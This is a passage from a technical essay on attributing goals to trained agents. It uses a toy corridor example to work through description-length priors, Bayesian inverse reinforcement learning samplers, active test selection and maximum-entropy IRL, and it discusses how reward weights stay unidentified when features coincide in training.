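This holds because an interpreter for $V$ can be written in $U$. Putting it in front of any program in $V$ gives a program in $U$ that does the same thing and is longer only by the interpreter's length. The same argument works with $U$ and $V$ swapped, so $c$ need be no larger than the length of the longer interpreter.

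The constant does not depend on $x$, so it hardly matters when the descriptions are millions of bits long. But an analyst choosing between two short goals compares the lengths of their descriptions, and a change of language can shift the difference by up to $2c$ bits, which changes the odds by a factor of up to $2^{2c}$. In the corridor, $c = 2$ is enough for the reversal. With a 100-bit interpreter, the theorem would allow the odds to change by a factor of about $10^{60}$. Regular expressions and lists of features are not universal languages, so the theorem sets no limit on the change when an analyst uses them.

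*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) gives an extreme example of this: someone could design a language that encodes a favourite answer as "0" and makes every other answer extremely long. The paper excludes such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, but both corridor languages would count as reasonable.

In ordinary prediction the choice of language does little harm, because the data soon outweigh it. If one hypothesis gives each observed move a probability of 0.9 and its rival gives it 0.5, each move adds $\log_2(0.9/0.5) \approx 0.85$ bits of evidence for the first. Three moves overcome a handicap of 2 bits, and 236 moves overcome a handicap of 200. But when two hypotheses give every move the same probability, each move adds $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, so after a million training runs the odds are still 4 to 1 in one language and 1 to 4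 in the other.

An analyst who relies on description length should therefore repeat the calculation in another language that a colleague might reasonably have chosen. If a different reward is now the shortest, the comparison is not evidence about the agent. If one reward is hundreds of bits shorter in every language they try, the choice of language matters much less. A less extreme example is "reach the end cell, unless the corridor has more than fifty cells", which is longer than "reach the end cell" in any language without a special word for the exception.

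### Why a simple reward might be the right one

The most general argument for brevity comes from counting. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, set out the usual condition on a description language, that the lengths $\ell(h)$ of all the hypotheses satisfy

$$\sum_h 2^{-\ell(h)} \leq 1$$

At most $2^k$ hypotheses can have a length of $k$ bits or less, so a prior over infinitely many rewards must cover hypotheses of unlimited length. Its weights sum to 1, so at most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more, and beyond some length every hypothesis must have less than that. The same argument works for any threshold, so any such prior must eventually favour shorter hypotheses.

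This is a theorem, but a weak one for this purpose. It does not determine where the decline begins, so a prior could satisfy it and still give the 6-bit goal more weight than the 4-bit one, or even give half its weight to a single reward that takes a thousand bits to state. The argument also works equally well in the position language and the object language, so it cannot help choose between them.

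A second argument is that simplicity priors have excellent guarantees for prediction. Suppose an observer predicts an agent's actions by averaging over all hypotheses, each with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, and suppose that one of them, $h^*$, is true. Let $M$ be the probability that the average gives to everything the agent has done so far. Orseau and colleagues give the standard bound, which holds at every step:

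$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M(\text{actions})} - \log_2 \frac{1}{h^*(\text{actions})} \leq \ell(h^*)$$

The left-hand side is the observer's total surprise minus the total surprise of someone who knew the truth from the start. If the truth takes 6 bits to state, this difference cannot exceed 6 bits, however long the agent runs.

Suppose the corridor agent wants the coin, and the observer uses the position language and considers only the two goals. The observer predicts every training run perfectly. When the coin first appears in cell 2, with the agent in cell 3, the observer gives a move to the left a probability of 20%. The agent goes left, which is a surprise of $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, and the observer makes no further mistakes. The observer has stayed well within the bound but was wrong on the one occasion when the attribution mattered. The guarantee limits the total surprise, but not when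 the surprise comes or how much damage follows. If the agent never meets a moved coin, a wrong attribution adds nothing to the total.

Yang and colleagues state a related bound for someone who picks the shortest rule that fits $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen rule is wrong on at most a fraction

$$\frac{\ell(h^*) \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

of new examples from the same distribution. For a true rule of 6 bits, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, that is about 0.7%. The last condition is the important one. Training never puts the coin in cell 2, so a rule can be wrong about every such layout and still have an error rate of zero. Yang and colleagues make the same point about languages: two of them may select different rules, both with good guarantees on the training distribution, that disagree elsewhere.

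They give an example where the simplest rule is wrong, from a comparison of two ways of training language models on nested problems, such as doubling a number, squaring the result and adding one. One model has access to all the working so far. The other starts a new text for each subproblem and has access only to that text. The result of an inner step may happen to equal the final answer throughout training, so copying it from the full working is a shorter rule than solving the problem. The model with the full working could express the correct rule, but a preference for simplicity selects the shortcut. On problems only modestly longer than those in training, that model's accuracy collapsed, while the other model, from which the misleading text was hidden, remained accurate.

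The remaining argument is specific to rewards. Ramachandran and Amir, following Ng and Russell, describe the reward function as generally the most succinct representation of a task. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) develops the idea with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky. When a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict where you will end up without being able to predict the turns, because the objective is much simpler than the route. Michaud and colleagues expect this difference in complexity to grow as agents improve, since their behaviour becomes more elaborate while their objectives stay much the same. They add that human objectives are probably too complicated to write down by hand.

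Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at the game of go" predicts a great deal of what it does. In their gridworld experiment, a simple device chooses one of four directions in each of 24 contexts, so there are $4^{24}$ possible devices and specifying one takes 48 bits. The researchers allowed only four goals, one for each coloured balloon, so specifying a goal takes 2 bits. Part of that saving is genuine, and part comes from the researchers' short list of goals.

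This is a good argument for describing a capable agent by some reward. However, it compares rewards with policies, and the analyst usually has to compare one reward with another. "Win at Go" is far shorter than AlphaGo's weights, but that is no reason to prefer it to a slightly longer objective that agrees with it in every game played so far. In the corridor, the policy "always go right" is as short as either goal, so the argument gives no reason to prefer a reward even to a policy.

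### Advice to an observer and claims about training

All these arguments concern what an observer should believe when they lack better information. Whether training tends to produce agents with simple goals is a separate, causal question. An analyst can use Occam's razor to keep arbitrary exceptions out of the reward function they attribute to an agent without taking a view on whether gradient descent favours simple goals.

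Grünwald and Roos describe modern versions of minimum description length that replace the prior with a "luckiness function", which need not be a probability distribution. An analyst can use simplicity weights of this kind to choose a reward function without predicting how often anything will happen. But an analyst who says the agent is "80% likely to want the end cell" is using the weights as probabilities, and has to explain why they should match what training produces.

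An experiment by Michaud and colleagues shows why that needs evidence. They trained a network on exact reward values to predict reward in a small grid, where the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal block. The intended rule was to find the goal block in the first of two images and check whether the agent covered it in the second. The network seemed to depend almost entirely on the second image, so they guessed that it had learned to output 1 whenever no goal block was visible there. When they removed the block, the network output close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. With two blocks, it output about 0 when the agent reached one of them.

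The learned rule is arguably simpler because it needs only one image, but "the agent reached the goal" is shorter in a language with a word for reaching things. An analyst using that language would have attributed the wrong rule to the network. Michaud and colleagues found the right one by checking which pixels affected the network's output and then testing it on images that did not occur in training. The network predicted rewards and did not act, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents' goals. Agents trained on the faulty reward earned almost the same true reward as agents trained on the correct one, even in a grid with two goal blocks. The researchers expect a failure if the grid contained an object that deleted every goal block, because the faulty reward would lead the agent straight to it.

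Retraining a thousand copies of the corridor agent would test the causal claim directly. If the position language describes what training favours, about 80% of the copies, excluding those that have only a habit, should go right from cell 3 when the coin is in cell 2. If only 30% do, that language was the wrong one for predicting trained agents, however natural it seemed. The result would also provide a replacement measure, since odds of 70 to 30 mean that the coin is the shorter goal by $\log_2(70/30) \approx 1.2$ bits for this network and training method.

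## Weighing rewards with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The description length of a reward hypothesis sets its prior weight. To update that weight on the agent's behaviour, an observer also needs to know how probable each action would be if the agent were pursuing that reward. Ramachandran and Amir gave a rule for this in 2007, along with a way to compute the posterior when there are too many rewards to list. Their rule is still standard, but the methods for computing the posterior have changed a great deal.

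### From a reward to the probability of an action

The action value $Q^*(s,a;R)$ is the discounted total that an agent would collect under reward $R$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and acted optimally afterwards. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the more valuable an action is, the more likely the agent is to take it:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a;R)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*(s,a';R)\right)}$$

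This is the Boltzmann choice rule applied to action values. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, its choices approach optimal. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions gives the likelihood of the whole record.

Multiplying the probabilities of the agent's individual actions makes sense only if the agent is trying to maximise its reward at every step and its policy stays the same. Freezing the network's weights keeps the policy fixed, but any random exploratory moves left over from training must also be switched off. The product also treats repeated bad moves as independent, so three restarts in the same state count as three pieces of evidence. A network that misreads a layout once will probably misread it every time, so it is better to test three different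 layouts.

As with entropy-regularised agents, even a complete record of the policy doesn't determine the shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that if the reward can depend on where an action leads, the observer also can't tell how the reward is divided among the possible outcomes, only its average.

### The corridor before and after the coin moves

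In training, each move has the same value under "reach the coin" as under "reach the end cell". The table shows these values and the resulting probability of going right when $\beta = 10$.

| Cell | Value of right | Value of left | Probability of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

A run straight to cell 5 has a probability of about 0.41 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and the position language's odds for the end cell remain 4 to 1.

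Now the observer moves the coin to cell 2, starts the agent in cell 3 and sees it go left. The values calculated earlier for this layout (1 for left and 0.81 for right under "reach the coin", 0.729 and 0.9 under "reach the end cell") give these probabilities of going left:

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{coin}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.9}} \approx 0.870, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \text{end}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.71}} \approx 0.153$$

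The move favours the coin by about 5.7 to 1. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 4 gives posterior odds of about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.59 for the coin. If the agent had gone right, the probability of the end cell would have risen from 0.80 to 0.96.

Reporting only the 59% would hide how much of it came from the choice of language. Listing the contributions in bits is more informative. The prior counts 2 bits against the coin, the training runs count 0 bits however many there were, and the test counts 2.5 bits in the coin's favour. Readers who dislike the position language can then substitute their own prior.

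| Prior | Coin, before the test | After one left move | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position language | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Equal odds | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Object language | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

After one move, the observers' confidence in the coin still depends heavily on the prior. After two, all three are fairly confident in it, if the second move is independent evidence.

The denominator of the Boltzmann rule depends on the reward, so anyone repeating this calculation needs to keep it. Without it, the left move would appear to favour the coin by 15 to 1, because that figure compares what going left is worth under each hypothesis and ignores the option of going right.

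### When there are too many rewards to list

Ramachandran and Amir wanted to infer a separate reward for every state. Besides the Laplace prior, they suggested a Gaussian prior for the same kind of task and a uniform prior when the observer knows only the range of the rewards. For planning tasks with a few goal states, they suggested a Beta distribution that puts most of its weight near the lowest and highest rewards.

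These priors all treat the states as independent. For adventure games, in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure, Ramachandran and Amir used an Ising prior, from the physics of magnets, which links the rewards of states that differ in one detail. Whether a door is locked hardly matters once the agent has the treasure, so two states that differ only in the lock should have similar rewards. The Ising prior recovered the rewards more accurately than the uniform and Gaussian priors did. It favours simplicity in a modest sense, by giving higher probability to rewards that don't depend on irrelevant details, but Ramachandran and Amir chose it knowing how such games work.

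With one unknown number per state, there is generally no formula for the posterior, so they draw samples from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Pick a random reward function from a fine grid of possibilities and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward. If not, update it with a few steps of planning, starting from the current policy.
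4. Divide the posterior of the proposed reward by that of the current one. Move to the proposed reward if the ratio is at least 1, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio.
5. Return to step 2.

In the long run, the algorithm visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. It uses only ratios of these probabilities, so the observer doesn't have to calculate $P(O)$, the overall probability of the behaviour.

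Ramachandran and Amir prove that for $N$ states and a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within an error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in a number of steps proportional to $N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$. The proof treats the denominator of the Boltzmann rule as a constant and requires every reward to be smaller than a bound proportional to $1/N$. Dividing every reward by $N$ has the same effect on the likelihood as dividing $\beta$ by $N$, so the more states there are, the noisier the observer must assume the agent to be for the guarantee to apply. Ramachandran and Amir consider the bound harmless because one can scale the rewards up afterwards without changing the optimal policy, but with $\beta$ fixed, this scaling changes the likelihood.

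### Which summary to report

An observer who wants a single reward function can report the posterior mean, the median or the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Ramachandran and Amir preferred measures such as the mean, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may be unrepresentative. They also proved that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

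Choi and Kim found that this policy can contradict the observed behaviour. In their example, five states form a row. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other sends it back to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to move right. The observer sees the agent try to move right in every state, already knows the three middle rewards, and has a prior centred on the true values of the other two. But under the posterior mean, the best action in the leftmost state is the one that returns the agent to that state. With a uniform prior, the same error appears in the two leftmost states. The MAP reward gives the correct policy in both cases.

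The mean reward can fail to reproduce the agent's behaviour because the Boltzmann rule gives some weight to rewards under which the observed actions were mistakes. There are so many of these rewards that together they can move the average away from the rewards that fit. This is consistent with Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, under which the mean reward is the best choice on average for someone who has to act on the agent's behalf without being sure what it wants. An analyst trying to explain the agent needs a reward that reproduces what it did.

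Choi and Kim then compared the two estimates in gridworlds. With the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate did better in every setting where they ran both. In one setting, its policy fell 0.16 short of the optimum, while the mean's policy fell 2.21 short. Their results with a uniform prior were mixed, although they describe the MAP estimate as consistently better. Its policies were better in three of four settings, but its reward weights were further from the truth in all four.

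Averaging rewards causes a different problem in the corridor. Before the test, the mean reward is 0.8 for reaching the end cell plus 0.2 for reaching the coin. Suppose the coin is in cell 2 and the episode continues after the first success. An agent with the mean reward would go from cell 3 to the end cell and then come back for the coin, which neither hypothesis predicts. When there are only a few distinct candidates, the observer should report the probability of each and average their predictions instead of their rewards. Here the averaged prediction is a 30% chance that the agent goes left.

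### Computing the posterior today

PolicyWalk is slow because moving from a reward to its action values can require solving a planning problem. The reverse calculation is much cheaper:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

In the training corridor, going right from cell 3 is worth 0.9 and leads to cell 4, where the best move is worth 1. The reward for going right from cell 3 is therefore $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler based on this calculation. It proposes action values, calculates the rewards they imply, and uses those rewards to evaluate the prior. On a grid with 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk.

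One of their small grids also shows why separate estimates for each state can mislead. The agent always headed for a state that ended the episode, where the true reward was 10. The posterior included mildly negative rewards for that state, because the agent might have been escaping penalties elsewhere. That explanation works only if the other rewards are negative too, and reporting one interval per state hides this connection.

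Sampling still takes hours on simple control tasks. Variational methods are faster because they choose a convenient family of distributions and adjust its parameters to approximate the posterior. AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of the action values. One term of its objective fits the observed actions, another keeps the rewards close to the prior, and a third ties the rewards to the action values (*X-KD*, 2026).

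*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces QVIRL, which keeps a full distribution over the action values. QVIRL trains a neural network to output a mean and a spread for each value, and to estimate how the values vary together. It then derives a distribution over rewards from the equation above, using an approximation for the maximum. In tests on 100 random 64-state grids with five short demonstrations each, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of cases, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk's and only 52.1% for AVRIL's.

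QVIRL can also learn from raw pixels. On the Atari game Pong, its policy scored 19.7, close to the 20.0 of a strong imitation method that gives no posterior. The Atari tests measured game scores and how well the method predicted the expert's moves, so they don't show that the posterior over rewards was accurate. The calibration evidence comes from the small grids, where the researchers generated the rewards from the same prior that the method used.

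QVIRL is also of limited use to someone who wants to favour short descriptions, because its objective relies on Gaussian priors. In the Atari games, these priors encode the assumption that similar images have similar rewards. In continuous environments, the user also sets a coefficient that weights the prior relative to the data. A prior based on program length doesn't fit this scheme. For now, the practical way to use one is to list candidate rewards, compute the action values of each, and apply Bayes' theorem as in the corridor.

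### Reward size and competence

The likelihood depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the action values, so multiplying every reward by 10 and dividing $\beta$ by 10 leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, but it can greatly change the prior probability.

The shaping example gave two versions of "reach the end cell", one with a reward of 1 for entering cell 5 and the other with four fines that sum to 0.588. Under a Laplace prior with $b = 1$, the fines have a higher prior density by a factor of $e^{1-0.588} \approx 1.5$. If the observer sets $\beta$ to 1 instead of 10, both rewards must be ten times larger to explain the same behaviour, and the factor becomes $e^{4.12} \approx 62$. The prior odds in favour of the fines rise about fortyfold, although neither the behaviour nor the stated prior has changed. A prior on the size of rewards is therefore also an assumption about the agent's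 competence, and an analyst should report it together with $\beta$.

$\beta$ also determines how informative a test is. The table shows the effect of one left move from cell 3, starting from the position language's prior.

| $\beta$ | Likelihood ratio for the coin | Posterior for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 0.59 |
| 80 | 870,000 | above 0.9999 |

The observer can't tell the two goals apart from the training runs, but can use the runs to put a lower bound on $\beta$. If the agent never goes left from cell 1 in 1,000 runs, the observer can be 95% confident that it does so with probability below about 0.3%. The two moves there differ in value by only 0.0729, so $\beta$ must be at least 80. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) recommends this kind of calibration for people, by asking them to pursue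 a known reward and fitting $\beta$ to what they do.

But an agent that was reliable in training may be less reliable when the coin is somewhere new. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ does much more damage than underestimating it. If the agent makes a mistake, the likelihood of its true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues likewise found it generally safer to underestimate $\beta$ slightly. The observer can also allow for a small chance of failure. Assuming a 1% chance that the unfamiliar layout makes the agent move at random reduces the likelihood ratio at $\beta = 80$ from 870,000 to about 200, which is still strong evidence.

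### Choosing the next test

Since training runs can't separate tied hypotheses, the observer should look for situations in which their predictions differ. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, score each possible starting state by its expected information gain about the reward:

$$\text{EIG}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid R, s_0}\left[\log p(\tau \mid R, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0)\right]$$

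Here $\tau$ is the behaviour the observer would see. The first term is the log probability of $\tau$ under a particular reward, and the second is the log of its average probability across all rewards, weighted by the current posterior. If every reward gives the same prediction, the two terms are equal and the test provides no information about the reward.

With $\beta = 10$ and 80% confidence in the end cell, the first move of another training run provides 0 bits of information. The first move from cell 3 with the coin in cell 2 provides 0.27 bits on average. Starting in cell 4 with the coin in cell 3 raises this to 0.30 bits, because the agent is then next to both targets and each hypothesis predicts its move with more certainty.

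Testing the agent where its next action is hardest to predict can fail completely. In a sealed cell where neither move does anything, both hypotheses predict a 50% chance of each move, so the action is as unpredictable as possible but reveals nothing about the goal. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" of this kind. An earlier method based on unpredictability chose the jail every time and learned nothing useful, while methods based on information gain found the optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

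The best test also depends on what the attribution is for. If the observer only needs to predict which way the agent will turn, knowing which move is better may be enough, and measuring by how much would waste tests. For this, the same paper gives a second score, which targets states where a policy based on the current posterior might choose badly. In one set of grids with only two starting states, a version of this score weighted towards the states the policy would visit produced better policies than the score for learning the reward.

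### A penalty that needs no simplicity prior

Bayesian methods can penalise complicated models even when nobody has put a preference for simplicity into the prior. The penalty comes from the evidence, which *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as the likelihood averaged over the prior on rewards:

$$P(O) = \int P(O \mid R)\,P(R)\,dR$$

To compare two families of rewards, the observer computes this average for each. A flexible family can fit many different records of behaviour, but most of its members fit any particular record badly, which lowers the average.

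For example, compare "reach cell 5" with "reach cell $k$", where $k$ is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5. Suppose an agent is indifferent between moves once it has reached its target. After one straight run to cell 5 with $\beta = 10$, the likelihood of "reach cell $k$", averaged over $k$, is 56% of the likelihood of "reach cell 5", a penalty of about 0.85 bits. After 20 such runs, only $k = 5$ still fits well, and the penalty is almost exactly 2 bits, the number needed to specify one of four cells. An observer who just chose the best-fitting $k$ would miss this penalty.

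The same penalty helps when an agent may have several goals. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method by Michini and How that divides behaviour into segments, without fixing their number in advance, and explains each with a simple sub-goal. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses a related prior so that different trajectories can come from different rewards. Each extra goal has to improve the fit enough to justify the added flexibility, though these priors also include an explicit assumption about how many groups to expect.

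The automatic penalty works only on parameters that affect the observed behaviour, so it can't favour one reward over another when both predict that behaviour equally well. Suppose the observer gives half the prior weight to "reach the end cell" and splits the other half evenly among a family of 64 rewards. These agree with "reach the end cell" in short corridors, but each sends the agent to a different place when the corridor has more than fifty cells. Every member of the family fits the training runs equally well, so averaging over them doesn't lower the family's marginal likelihood, and the family keeps half the probability after any amount of training data. "Reach the end cell" is still 64 times as probable as any one member of the family, so a MAP estimate would select it, but the observer should still think it 50% likely that the agent has one of the other rewards. To lower that probability,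 the observer would need a test in a long corridor or an explicit prior that gives the whole family less weight.

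## What maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning settles and what it leaves open

Bayesian IRL is hard to scale, so many analysts use maximum-entropy IRL, which returns one set of reward weights instead of a posterior. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call its modern version the most popular formulation of IRL. The entropy principle breaks ties between models of behaviour but leaves ties between rewards unresolved.

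### From feature counts to probabilities

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by a list of features $f(s)$, such as the type of road a driver is on. Adding these up along a trajectory $\tau$ gives its feature counts $f(\tau)$. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$, so a trajectory's total reward is $\theta \cdot f(\tau)$. A model with the same average feature counts as the agent therefore earns the same average reward for any weights $\theta$, so an observer can match the agent's performance without knowing its reward function.

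Many distributions over trajectories have the right average counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would express preferences that the counts don't require. If $\tilde f$ is the agent's average, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise} \quad -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = \tilde f, \quad \sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$$

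To solve it, attach a multiplier to each constraint, $\theta$ for the counts and $\mu$ for the total probability, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + \theta \cdot f(\tau) + \mu = 0$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}$$

Each trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The reward weights enter only as the Lagrange multipliers that make the model's average feature counts match those in the demonstrations. To find them, the observer starts with a guess, computes the model's average counts, raises the weight of any feature whose count is too low, lowers the weight of any whose count is too high, and repeats. This is gradient ascent on the likelihood of the demonstrations.

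In the corridor, suppose the agent has exactly four moves and ignore discounting. There are 16 sequences of moves, and only four moves right reach cell 5. An agent that never failed would drive the weight to infinity, so suppose this one is slightly clumsy and succeeds in 90% of its runs. With a single feature for success, the model needs

$$\frac{e^{w}}{e^{w} + 15} = 0.9$$

so $e^w = 135$ and $w \approx 4.9$. The 15 failing sequences share the remaining 10% equally. The real agent might always fail in the same way, but the success count contains no information about that.

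Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. A model that applies the Boltzmann choice rule to each turn scored 77.3%. If three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share a first turn, the turn-by-turn model assigns a probability of 50% to the third route and 25% to each of the others, while the maximum-entropy model assigns each a third.

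### When chance affects the outcome

The derivation above assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state. For random dynamics, the 2008 paper multiplies $e^{\theta \cdot f(\tau)}$ by the probability of the transitions in $\tau$, on the assumption that randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that this makes the modelled agent seek risks, because a trajectory with a high enough reward can have a high probability however unlikely its transitions are.

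For example, suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The 2008 formula weights each option by its average exponentiated reward. The weights are $e^1 \approx 2.7$ for the guaranteed reward and $0.1e^5 + 0.9 \approx 15.7$ for the gamble, so the formula gives the gamble a probability of 85%, even though its average reward is only 0.5.

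Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this by changing which entropy the observer maximises. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action, given what the agent has seen by then:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Randomness in the environment no longer adds to the total, and the model can't choose actions as if it knew how later chances would turn out. The solution is a recursion, given here in the discounted form that Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, use:

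$$Q(s,a) = \theta \cdot f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

This is the policy of the entropy-regularised agent described earlier, with $\lambda = 1$. The agent averages over outcomes before taking the exponential, so it gambles in only 38% of cases. An observer who knew the value of the certain reward and applied the 2008 formula to this agent's behaviour would infer that the prize was worth about 2 instead of 5. The two methods agree when the dynamics are deterministic.

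The 2010 paper also proves that, for an observer who knows the dynamics and the average feature counts, the maximum causal entropy policy has the smallest possible worst-case log loss (the observer's average surprise at the agent's actions) over all agents consistent with them. This is a good reason to use the policy to predict behaviour in the environment where the observer measured the counts. The guarantee does not extend to an environment where features that always occurred together no longer do.

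### What the entropy principle chooses between

Published descriptions often blur whether the maximum-entropy principle selects a policy or a reward function. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) says that researchers often use the principle "to obtain the unique reward function". *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a choice among the reward weights that match the feature counts, and Gleave and Toyer write of breaking ties between reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) is more careful. It says that the observer selects one policy from those that match the agent's features, and recovers a reward only implicitly.

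Maximising entropy cannot settle the choice between the weights, because entropy is a property of behaviour. In the deterministic case, exactly one distribution over trajectories has the greatest entropy among those with the right counts. Any set of weights that yields the right counts through the exponential formula must yield that distribution, and therefore the same entropy. Ziebart and colleagues made the same point in 2008 when they called recovering an agent's exact weights an ill-posed problem.

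The principle doesn't favour short rewards either. Adding a thousand exceptions to a reward doesn't change the distribution it produces, or therefore the entropy, if those exceptions never arise in training.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an exact test for such ties. Two weight vectors produce the same distribution over trajectories if and only if their difference lies in a direction where the loss function has no curvature. With deterministic dynamics and $\lambda = 1$, that curvature is the covariance matrix of the feature counts, which an analyst can compute. They also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. However, their measure of error excludes the directions without curvature, and more demonstrations do not reduce the uncertainty in those directions.

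### Dividing the weight between two identical features

Now give the corridor model two features, one that counts reaching the coin and one that counts reaching the end cell. In training, the two counts are always equal, so every trajectory's total reward depends only on the sum of the weights:

$$w_{\text{coin}} f_{\text{coin}}(\tau) + w_{\text{end}} f_{\text{end}}(\tau) = (w_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{end}})\, f_{\text{end}}(\tau)$$

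The two weights must sum to 4.9, but they could be 4.9 and 0, 0 and 4.9, or 10 and −5.1. Every entry of the covariance matrix is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so the log-likelihood has no curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount.

An analyst who runs the algorithm without a penalty will still get an answer, but the starting weights determine how it divides the reward between the coin and the end cell. The gradient is the same for both weights, so ordinary gradient ascent always changes them by the same amount. If both start at 0, they both finish at 2.45. If the coin's weight starts at 3 and the end cell's at 0, they finish at 3.95 and 0.95.

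A penalty makes the choice explicit, provided that it distinguishes the candidates. An L2 penalty sums the squares of the weights, which gives 12 for an equal split and 24 when one feature has all the weight, so it favours the equal split. An L1 penalty is 4.9 for every split without a negative weight, so it leaves these splits tied. The analyst could instead penalise each feature that has a non-zero weight by its length in the position language, which gives 4 bits for the end cell, 6 for the coin and 10 for both. This penalty puts all the weight on the end cell, or on the coin if the lengths come from the object language.

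To see what these choices predict, put the coin in cell 2, start the agent in cell 3 and give it two moves. Touching the coin does not end the run. Two of the four possible sequences start by going left and touch the coin, one reaches the end cell, and one (right, then left) reaches neither. The chance of going left first is therefore

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{2e^{w_{\text{coin}}}}{2e^{w_{\text{coin}}} + e^{w_{\text{end}}} + 1}$$

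| Rule for dividing the weight | Weights (coin, end cell) | Chance of going left first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any pair that sums to 4.9 | Anything from 0% to 100% |
| L1 penalty | Any such pair without a negative weight | 1% to 99% |
| L2 penalty | 2.45 and 2.45 | 65% |
| Bits, position language | 0 and 4.9 | 1% |
| Bits, object language | 4.9 and 0 | 99% |

Equal weights describe an agent that wants both things, like the averaged reward in the Bayesian example, so the 65% does not express uncertainty about which goal the agent has. An observer who thought the two single goals equally likely would instead expect any one agent to go left almost every time or almost never. The 65% exceeds 50% because the coin is closer, so more sequences reach it. With equal weights and four moves, the most probable sequence, at 45%, is one move left and then three right, which collects both targets.

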